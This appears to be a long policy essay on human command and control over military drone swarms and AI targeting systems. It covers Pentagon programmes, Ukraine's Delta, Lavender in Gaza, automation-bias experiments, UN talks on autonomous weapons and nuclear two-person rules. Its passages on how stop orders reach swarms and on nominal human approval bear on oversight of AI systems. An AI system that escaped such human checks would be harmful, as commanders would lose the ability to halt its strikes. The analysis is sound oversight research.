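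### One operator for many vehicles

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator, software that translates a commander's intent, whether spoken, typed or entered by touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) names three sponsors: the Navy; the unit itself, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon; and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over an earlier drone-buying programme called Replicator.

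In the announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then the head of DAWG, said he wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He added that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes the detailed guidance for companies, which requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control". That worry is sensible, because the major could be looking at a map that shows ten drones following her orders when six of them lost contact ten minutes ago. NextGen Defense reports that the vehicles must also stay within constraints that the operator sets.

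The guidance that Breaking Defense quotes also requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent links, and perhaps eventually with no connection to the cloud. Engineers could meet this requirement by putting copies of the orchestrator on several vehicles, although copies that lost contact might follow an outdated order.

One of the guidance's sample commands, which is close to a stop order, tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", without saying what to do if one does. A lieutenant would probably ask, but the contest's sponsors want software that adapts its plan without stopping to ask for new instructions. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published what must happen when the operator orders everything to stop, or whether that order has to go through the software that interprets speech, which could misinterpret it. A button that sent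 a fixed code straight to the vehicles would avoid that risk.

A separate Defense Innovation Unit solicitation, for uncrewed cargo vessels, is more concrete. One person must be able to control several vessels, send them to new waypoints and make them loiter. Operators must also be able to pass control of a vessel to each other, which keeps authority clear as long as the software records who has control at any moment.

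The contest was supposed to run in stages over about six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced. Evaluators have run live tests and looked at whether each entry reduces the operator's workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the Pentagon will publish results only when the competition ends. Until then, nobody outside the contest can tell how often these programs misunderstand an order.

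### Four drones and three tanks

Accounts of a smaller Pentagon experiment, called Swarm Forge, seem to differ on whether a drone or a human chose the targets. On 8 January 2026, a "brain" drone led three expendable attack drones against three simulated tanks, and they struck almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the brain drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the rest to the AI.

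The four drones were an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 if the narrator was right, and semi-autonomous if Auterion was. Auterion's account is more specific and probably the better one, though the company has a commercial reason to stress human control. Either way, the design is hierarchical, with one machine directing three others. An order to stop that reaches only the leader would not stop followers that have already begun their dives and can't receive it, and neither account covers this problem.

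### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. A pilot or an operator on the ground gives the aircraft a task, and its software chooses the manoeuvres. The Air Force keeps the mission software separate from the flight software and owns the standard for connecting them, so one company's mission software can run on another company's jet. According to *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, an article on the Russian news site Newsinfo.ru, General Atomics and Anduril compete to supply the airframes and six firms write autonomy software.

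The main purpose of this split is to avoid dependence on one supplier, but it might also help with command. In principle, an operator could shut down the mission software and let the flight software bring the aircraft home, much as a runtime monitor hands over to a simple backup. The Air Force has published little about how a stop order works in practice, or about which decisions several of these aircraft would make among themselves.

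### Maven and the Agent Network

Maven Smart System is intelligence and targeting software that runs on technology from the data company Palantir. Bondar and Mande report in a CSIS paper that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in March 2026, which gave it formal standing in the budget. It also became, in effect, the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect every sensor and weapon across the forces. Maven gives commanders a shared picture of the enemy, but Bondar and Mande point out that its makers didn't build it to plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of drones.

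The Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June, builds on the same technology. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Defense Department), describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", so a commander still stops an attack by giving the order to her forces.

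The agents decide which of thousands of reports deserve her attention. She can reject every option they offer, but she can't easily choose one they left out. The Pentagon promises to test the network rigorously. The Super Intelligence Office is now responsible for that testing. Soldier Systems (2026) noted in November that the office had changed its name from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

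### Delta, built from the front line up

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help Ukrainian soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It grew one application at a time, as units asked for more. It now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps tell friend from foe, carries live video with AI analysis, and collects data from satellites and acoustic sensors as well as reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and Bondar and Mande think it couldn't manage them without a shared system like Delta.

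Delta distributes information much more than it delegates decisions to machines. A commander still decides on each strike, a pilot flies each drone, and the software mostly helps them avoid interfering with each other. To stop a strike, the commander tells the pilot, who can break off if the radio link still works. People can spot conflicts on the shared map before anyone fires, which provides much of the coherence that armies want from a single commander.

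Bondar and Mande attribute Delta's success to its focus on what users needed, instead of on giving a commander "the ability to micromanage the entire force". Russia's front-line drone software grew in a similar way, and Russia has largely shelved a twenty-year-old project to connect its forces from the top down. These are two armies in the same war, so the lesson may not apply to a navy in the Pacific. But Delta is the clearest case of a system that was not designed mainly to meet a demand for tighter control from above.

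### How far the pattern holds

A Swedish programme comes closer to the three levels. In January 2025, Saab and the Swedish armed forces announced software that would let soldiers control up to 100 drones of different sizes at once. The drones would cooperate on tasks such as reconnaissance. The table compares the programme with the other cases.

| Case | Who authorises | What the machines settle | What a stop order does |
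|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator contest | One operator, following a commander's intent | Detailed tasks and movements | Unpublished, though vehicles must accept an order to hold |
| Swarm Forge | One operator, by Auterion's account | How and when three drones attack | Unpublished |
| Uncrewed fighters | A pilot or ground operator | Manoeuvres within a task | Little published |
| Maven and the Agent Network | The commander | Which findings and options to present | Goes to the forces, since the agents don't strike |
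| Delta | The commander of each strike | Very little | Reaches the pilot, who breaks off if the link works |
| Swedish swarm | The soldier in control | How to share out the work | Little published |

In the orchestrator contest, Swarm Forge and the Swedish swarm, a person directs software or a lead drone, which in turn directs machines that do some of the coordinating themselves. The uncrewed fighters may end up with the same three levels. The Agent Network has the top two levels but no machines of its own below them, and in Delta people do most of the coordinating. The three-level pattern therefore fits the systems armies are testing better than those they have used in combat. The column for stop orders has clear answers only for systems in which people still control the weapons directly.

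### Does the demand for one authority explain it?

A design with one person at the top doesn't prove that anyone insisted on a single authority, because the builders might have had other reasons for it. A document that states a requirement about command is better evidence, but few of the cases have one. The orchestrator announcement and its guidance state such requirements, as does the cargo-vessel solicitation. The Agent Network release describes a finished product, so it is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon demanded. For Swarm Forge there is only a short video and a company's account of it.

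Even the relevant documents mostly specify one *operator*, which is different from one authority because several operators can answer to one commander. The Pentagon wants a single operator more to save labour than to unify command. Breaking Defense describes the current model as needing at least one trained person for each drone, and strikes in Ukraine usually take several. An army would want to reduce that number even if it didn't care who was in charge.

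Saving labour can't be the whole explanation, though, because a system with no operator would save more. The Pentagon is paying for displays that let a person understand what the machines are doing and why, even though they make the software harder to build. The demand for human authority seems to have changed the design in this case.

Incompatible software is the best explanation for having a separate orchestrator. Bondar and Mande complain that every drone manufacturer supplies control software that works only with its own drones. Each American service is also building its own command network, on top of Maven or beside it. Connecting 400 types of drone directly to four command networks would take 1,600 translation programs. A common standard would cut that to 404, one for each drone type and each network. In May 2026 the Army ran a sprint at Fort Carson to get its suppliers' systems to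 exchange data, which suggests that the problem is real and that buying one orchestrator won't be enough to fix it.

Limited bandwidth and jamming explain the local coordination at the bottom level, and the orchestrator guidance includes explicit plans for broken links. But jamming has no bearing on who should set the aim beforehand, because an army with two commanders would have just as good a reason to coordinate locally.

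Immature technology is harder to separate from the demand for authority as an explanation, because either would lead an army to have people choose the targets today. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that swarming is not yet a dependable battlefield capability. If recognition software became clearly better than people at telling launchers from lorries, an army that had kept people in charge only because machines made mistakes would let the machines choose, but an army that wanted someone to answer for each attack would not. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine leaves open full autonomy in future, which suggests that at least some of its officers want people in charge only because of those mistakes.

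### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has been more explicit about wanting a single authority over buying drones than over using them. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum Hegseth issued on 29 June, created an office to act as the "single joint integrator" of uncrewed systems. Its head sets technical standards, directs budgets, decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt its fielding. The office covers swarming software and the smaller classes of drone, but not existing major programmes. Hegseth gave the office power to direct staff elsewhere in the department for "unity of effort", but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

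That office now runs Project Agincourt, the team preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money, purchasing and training like those of the Army or Navy. Hegseth put Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, in charge of the project. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

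In early December 2026 the command was still a plan, with no commander. A one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, announced that its mission had official approval and set these deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: guidance to the forces, and direction to the services on careers in robotics.
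- 31 December 2026: talks with Congress about the command's powers.
- 7 January 2027: the Pentagon's choice of commander goes to the president.
- 1 October 2027: the command reaches its first working capability.

Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. But according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The analysis cites the relevant statute and is probably right. Under the same analysis, the special budget and purchasing powers may still need legislation, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. The command could therefore open on time without much of what Hegseth wants it for. The fallback in West and Strasiser's memo is for the defense secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has.

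Money is the more immediate problem. DAWG started with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in 2027. The money to start the command depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, Myers (2026) found the bill's passage in doubt. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has said that the $350 billion defence version "is not going to happen" and that one of about $100 billion has better prospects (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), so they will control the Senate by the time it considers a commander.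 A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers, but only the Senate version includes it.

Most of the evidence suggests that the Pentagon's Autowarcom would develop and supply uncrewed machines rather than direct them in battle. Its approved mission is to integrate the forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed capabilities. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a command dedicated to building and providing them. The closest model is probably Special Operations Command, which has its own purchasing powers and prepares forces that regional commanders usually direct.

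The evidence isn't conclusive. Combatant commands normally run operations. The mission statement also mentions delivering "persistent combat power", and Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations". The June memo's ban on directing forces applies to the office that runs Project Agincourt, and the president could give the new command wider powers. If the command kept control of its drones in someone else's theatre, the major and the swarm over her valley could be under different generals. The usual remedy is to put the drones under the theatre commander while they are there.

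### Bolen's swarm manoeuvre groups

Bolen's 2025 proposal in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* would gather drones into large formations that fight ahead of the troops. Armies now spread drones among existing units, as they spread tanks among the infantry in the First World War. A regiment for use over land would have 1,012 drones in nine subgroups and would support a division of soldiers. Three regiments would form a drone division, and three drone divisions would form a corps of roughly 9,000 drones.

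The subgroups have specialised jobs. Swarm groups of 100 cheap attack drones do most of the damage, while other groups scout, jam radars, relay messages or fire from a distance. A command group of remotely piloted drones lets people give the formation new tasks. The whole force would raid supply depots and headquarters, overwhelm defended airfields and ports, or protect a landing.

Putting a thousand drones in one regiment, rather than scattering them among infantry companies, could make authority clearer because they would share one place in the chain of command. But Bolen would give up human approval of individual attacks. His formations would work inside reconnaissance strike zones like Azerbaijan's, and other units could fire into a zone without clearance if no friendly troops were there. He wants to cut the time between finding a target and attacking it to seconds.

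Bolen would also let people approve some decisions long before the event. The formations could launch without a person's approval if they detected an enemy first strike, and could carry out prepared war plans if a human approved or "engagement criteria" were met. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a faulty sensor could send a thousand drones towards another country before its government or Bolen's had decided to fight. Political control of the armed forces is supposed to prevent that.

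In Bolen's design, a stop order works only while the command group's link survives. If an enemy jams the drones, they follow their algorithms or "conduct a terminal attack". This is the opposite of a permission that expires when contact is lost. Bolen wants the enemy to gain nothing by jamming, and accepts that the commander can't call off the attack once it begins.

Bolen doesn't claim this would work today. He lists gaps in endurance, identification of friendly forces, communications and protection against jamming, and wants war games and small field trials first. His proposal is useful mainly because it keeps the human chain of command while removing people from nearly every decision to attack. A joint commander would draw the zone and choose the mission, and could truthfully say they had authorised everything that happened inside the zone.

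## How much human control is enough?

Bolen's joint commander could authorise strikes across a whole zone without looking at a single target. Under the American standard, that could be enough human control. Many other governments want a stricter standard, but they don't agree on what she would have to do.

### Judgment and control

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rival standard, meaningful human control, requires people to keep substantive control over each use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase from 2013. No treaty defines it, so the right-hand column below combines what its supporters commonly ask for.

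| | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise judgment | The user must also be able to foresee and limit the weapon's effects, which rules out some designs |
| Authorisation | A person decides to use the weapon and may approve a class of target | A person must know enough about the place and the likely targets to judge this particular attack, and must limit its area, duration and scale |
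| Engagement | Nobody has to approve or watch each strike | Somebody must be able to act if circumstances change, though many supporters don't demand approval of each strike |
| Main defenders | The United States | The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaigners and many states that want a treaty |

A lot depends on what counts as one "use of force". The definition hardly matters for a single missile. With a swarm, the major's order to attack launchers in a valley could count as one use of force or twenty, and she would need to know something about each launcher only if it counted as twenty.

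The US government prefers the term "judgment" to "control" because an operator can have complete control over a weapon and still not think about what it does. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, American officials argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends exercises little or no judgment. They also thought automation could carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than manual control. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the talks didn't strictly need a definition of autonomous weapons, since the law of war applies to every weapon. It offered a definition anyway because, without a shared one, governments had come to expect different things from the talks.

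The ICRC wants some limits that don't depend on the commander's judgment. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it is hard to imagine such a weapon reliably sparing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Against objects, it would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. These remain military objectives, whereas a civilian bus that is a lawful target while carrying troops in the morning may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

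Neither proposal would have saved the farmer. The major had approved only launchers, which are military by nature, and the scout mistook the farmer's lorry for one. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would have mattered if she had approved "any vehicle carrying ammunition", since lorries also carry other things.

### Can she change her mind after launch?

At the UN expert group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, governments argued over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, shows that the dispute over word order reflected a real disagreement.

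Israel's delegate favoured putting "control" first, because "human judgment and control" could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. He thought people could also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. He wanted the text to require a lawful result and leave open how armies achieve it.

Pakistan's delegate objected to a draft sentence that let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack will be lawful. A commander could meet that requirement by making the determination in good faith, even if she could do nothing about the weapon after launching it. He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgments, including when changing circumstances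 call for a new judgment.

Singapore's delegate had already objected that the Irish wording seemed to imply constant human control. The delegate said this would contradict the idea of autonomy and couldn't work in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway denied that it meant this. The Norwegian delegate said that if the law requires someone to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the system then.

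Norway's argument is stronger, at least for the major's drones. If their permission to strike expires unless she renews it, she can act on a change of mind even during jamming, without constant monitoring. Under Bolen's design, in which jammed drones may carry out a final attack, she couldn't do so, however carefully she had planned.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. The ICRC's delegate accepted that the law, which requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. According to Pakistan, the United States had proposed that morning that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including steps they take before using the weapon. The camps still disagree about whether those earlier steps can be enough on their own.

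Military sceptics can also point out that machines have long had a role in targeting. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, which combined data from many radars, generated tracks of possible attackers and showed operators which defences were within range. Later versions could send updates straight to the "shooters" without a person in between. This history is a good reason not to treat every automated step as a loss of control. It is a weaker argument about target selection on land, where civilians are far more likely to be present than in the skies over the Arctic.

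### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what makes control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They turned this into two conditions for machines.

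**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. **Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to recognise that others may justly hold that person responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the system or approve its actions, so a commander can meet both with a weapon that runs unattended for an hour. An operator who presses the button by reflex may still fail to meet either condition.

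Suppose the major has approved strikes on launchers in one valley, and her drones choose the individual targets. She wants to protect her troops from missiles and avoid killing civilians. One can check for tracking by changing the facts and asking whether the drones would behave differently. Would they hold fire if the launcher were a lorry, if children gathered beside it, or if its crew walked out with their hands up? A swarm whose software recognises only launchers would still fire in the last two cases, because it doesn't respond to children or surrender. The auction doesn't help, since the bids reflect fuel and distance.

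Whether the drones can tell launchers from lorries depends on the valley as well as on the software. Suppose the scout finds 95 percent of launchers and mislabels 2 percent of lorries, which may look excellent in a test report. In a valley with 5 launchers and 200 lorries, the expected share of "launchers" that are really lorries is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.02}{200 \times 0.02 + 5 \times 0.95} \approx 46\%$$

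In a valley with 5 launchers and only 10 lorries, the error rate is about 4 percent. The same drones track the major's reasons tolerably well in one place and terribly in the other, so she also sets the error rate when she draws the boundary, whether or not she knows it.

That makes tracing harder than it looks. The engineer knows about the 2 percent error rate but has never heard of the valley, while the major knows the road is busy on market days but hasn't been told the error rate. Together they know enough to predict the strike on the farmer, but no single person understands the likely effects. The swarm therefore fails the tracing condition even though the chain of command is clear. An army could fix this fairly easily by giving the major the error rate and training her to apply it. She would then have both the understanding and the responsibility.

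The tracking condition needs a rule for whose reasons take priority when they conflict, as when the lieutenant wants every launcher gone and the government wants to avoid escalation. In an army, the chain of command supplies that rule. The tracing condition requires less than military doctrine does. A civilian engineer who understands and answers for the system would satisfy it, but doctrine also calls for a commander who can do both.

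### Control spread over many people

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that people who debate autonomous weapons often misunderstand ordinary ones. In the conventional air strike she describes, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb may never see the target. The pilot mostly relies on the work of other people, who chose the target, estimated how many civilians the bomb might harm and picked the weapon. If control means that the person who releases the weapon must personally judge the target, many strikes that nobody calls autonomous would not count as under human control.

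NATO divides targeting into six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, analysts match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and someone assesses the results. Ekelhof argues that human control is distributed across this whole process, so looking for it only in the last few seconds makes little sense.

The British delegate made a similar case in September. She said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls armed forces use, and that concentrating on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life could mean missing others. Bangladesh's delegate worried instead that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria's delegate wanted wording that would exclude "nominal or ineffective" involvement.

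Spreading control among several people can leave nobody exercising it, because each may reasonably assume that somebody else has done the checking. The engineers who tested the scout expected an operator to look at its pictures. The staff who wrote the mission plan thought the engineers had validated its labels. The lieutenant saw the word "launcher" and knew that the major had approved launchers. Each of them did a recognisable job, but none of them checked whether the lorry was in fact a launcher.

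Ekelhof is right about the pilot, but the pilot's case differs from the major's because somebody had examined that particular building and decided it was a lawful target before the pilot took off. When a commander approves a class of targets, perhaps nobody at any stage has examined the thing the weapon hits. Distributing control among people works when their separate jobs add up to a decision about the particular target. A useful question about any proposed system is who would be the last person to consider whether a given target was lawful, and what that person could see.

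### What experiments show about approval

Having a person approve each strike doesn't guarantee enough human control either, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that warned them about events on their gauges. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. The aid failed to mention six events, and students with the aid caught 59 percent of them, while students without it caught 97 percent. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

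In a smaller 2007 study with a task closer to the major's, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units, using software that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Correct advice made them faster. But when the more reliable software was wrong, people did worse if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. This difference disappeared with the less reliable software. People seem to stop checking a tool once it is usually right, which is worrying because armies will only field tools that are usually right.

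*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would change a simulated decision to kill when a robot disagreed with them. In two experiments, more than 550 participants briefly saw images marked with symbols as enemies or civilians, then identified one image from memory and decided whether to fire a simulated drone's missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, no better than chance. The experimenters had made the task hard on purpose. It is sensible to listen to a second opinion when you aren't sure what you saw, unless that opinion is worthless, as the robot's random advice was.

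Training might help, but a short introductory course could leave officers more likely to trust AI too much than they were before it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

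Hardly any of these participants were soldiers deciding on real strikes. Real consequences, or a lawyer in the room, might make people more careful. But none of the participants was in the sixth hour of a night shift with forty more targets to get through, and people become less attentive in that situation even without any bias.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of human approval in wartime comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after officers checked a sample of several hundred and found it about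 90 percent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would have removed hardly any of them. These figures are rough because the army didn't attack everyone the software marked.

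The Israeli military disputed the account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it complied with international law and military directives.

Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of Hamas, though he too stressed that people made the decisions. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch argued that the digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In December 2024 the New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported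 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, and that the army had adopted an unproven AI system to find targets on a vast scale. The military acknowledged it had changed its rules after the 7 October 2023 attack but maintained it followed the law.

There is good evidence that Israel used software to generate large numbers of targets and that its commanders tolerated more civilian deaths than before. The claim that officers reviewed targets for only 20 seconds rests on anonymous officers' accounts, which no outsider has been able to check, and practice may have varied between units. It is also hard to say how much of the harm came from the software, because an army that accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter will kill many civilians even if its target lists contain no errors.

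If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender failed both standards, including the American one, because the approvals they describe are almost exactly the reflexive button-pressing that the 2018 paper warned about. Lavender still wouldn't count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive or the UN drafts, because a person intervened before each strike. Rules that apply only when nobody intervenes could give an army a reason to add a person whose approval is only a formality.

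### What the UN talks have decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Its members work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

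The final wording requires "control and human judgment", the order that Israel and Britain had supported. The following week, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day. Russia wants each state to decide what forms human control should take. The governments did reach an agreement, but partly on words that each can interpret in its own way.

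Before the review conference in November, campaigners wanted more than endorsement of the group's report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed to a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree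 at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control.

None of this binds the major yet, but if it did, it would probably cover her valley. Just before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they approve a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system counts as autonomous. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, so a system approved to attack "launchers in this area"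 counts as autonomous under both.

The drafts are less clear about groups of machines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The draft never mentions swarms, but this definition could cover all ten drones as one system. It could also cover the scout, the allocation program and the armed drone together, even though each might fall outside the American definition separately. An earlier version, quoted in Sari (2026), applied "functionally integrated" only to the technological components. The December draft applies it to the whole combination, which fits a swarm a little better.

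The same draft would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS [lethal autonomous weapon systems] can undertake autonomously". A limit of three would allow three strikes if the ten drones count as one system, but thirty if each drone counts as a system. The chair left the number of engagements out of the wording he proposed in September, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to put it back. Norway's delegate called it "a very practical way" to keep a weapon's results in line with what the commander intended, because the commander would have to authorise the system again once it reached the limit. This may be the most useful limit in the draft for a swarm, since it is the only one of the four that would make the major look at the valley again after the third strike.

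## Should anyone besides the commander be able to refuse or stop an action?

Under Norway's limit on the number of engagements, the major could still authorise a fourth strike by herself. A veto would let someone else block it, and if no superior could overrule the refusal, the system would have two authorities instead of one. The veto could belong to a second officer, the company that supplied the software or the AI model itself.

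### Two keys and one president

The US two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present with a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and one person can't reach both. Many weapons also have code locks, called permissive action links, which prevent arming until someone enters a code that the crew doesn't normally hold. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO, some of which allied forces would have carried.

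The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, he needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The secretary of defense may advise him but has no vote.

These arrangements are compatible because the two officers check whether an order is genuine, not whether they agree with it. The president identifies himself with a code, and the crews compare the codes in the launch message with ones in their safe. If the codes match, the crews are expected to launch. If no order has come, each officer can stop the other from acting alone. The two-person rule therefore protects the president's sole authority by keeping anyone else from using it.

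In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers have a legal duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, including an order to use nuclear weapons. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, told senators in 2017 that he would have refused such an order, but he couldn't say what would have happened next. The launch system makes refusal by lower-ranking officers fairly ineffective. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained that five crews control each squadron of missiles and any two can launch them, so three crews could refuse without stopping the launch.

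The best-known case for requiring real consent is that of the Soviet submarine B-59. In October 1962, American ships were dropping practice depth charges near it to force it to the surface. By one officer's account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him down. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing and on whether he formally needed Arkhipov's consent. The case supports having a second senior person present, but it doesn't show that this person needs a veto, because Arkhipov may have only needed to persuade the captain.

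Requiring consent also makes wrong refusals more common. Suppose an officer wrongly approves 5 percent of the strikes that should be refused and wrongly refuses 5 percent of those that should go ahead. If two such officers judge independently and must both approve, the rate of wrong approvals falls to $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, but the rate of wrong refusals rises to $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. That trade-off is good for a nuclear weapon but very bad for an interceptor defending a ship.

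### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

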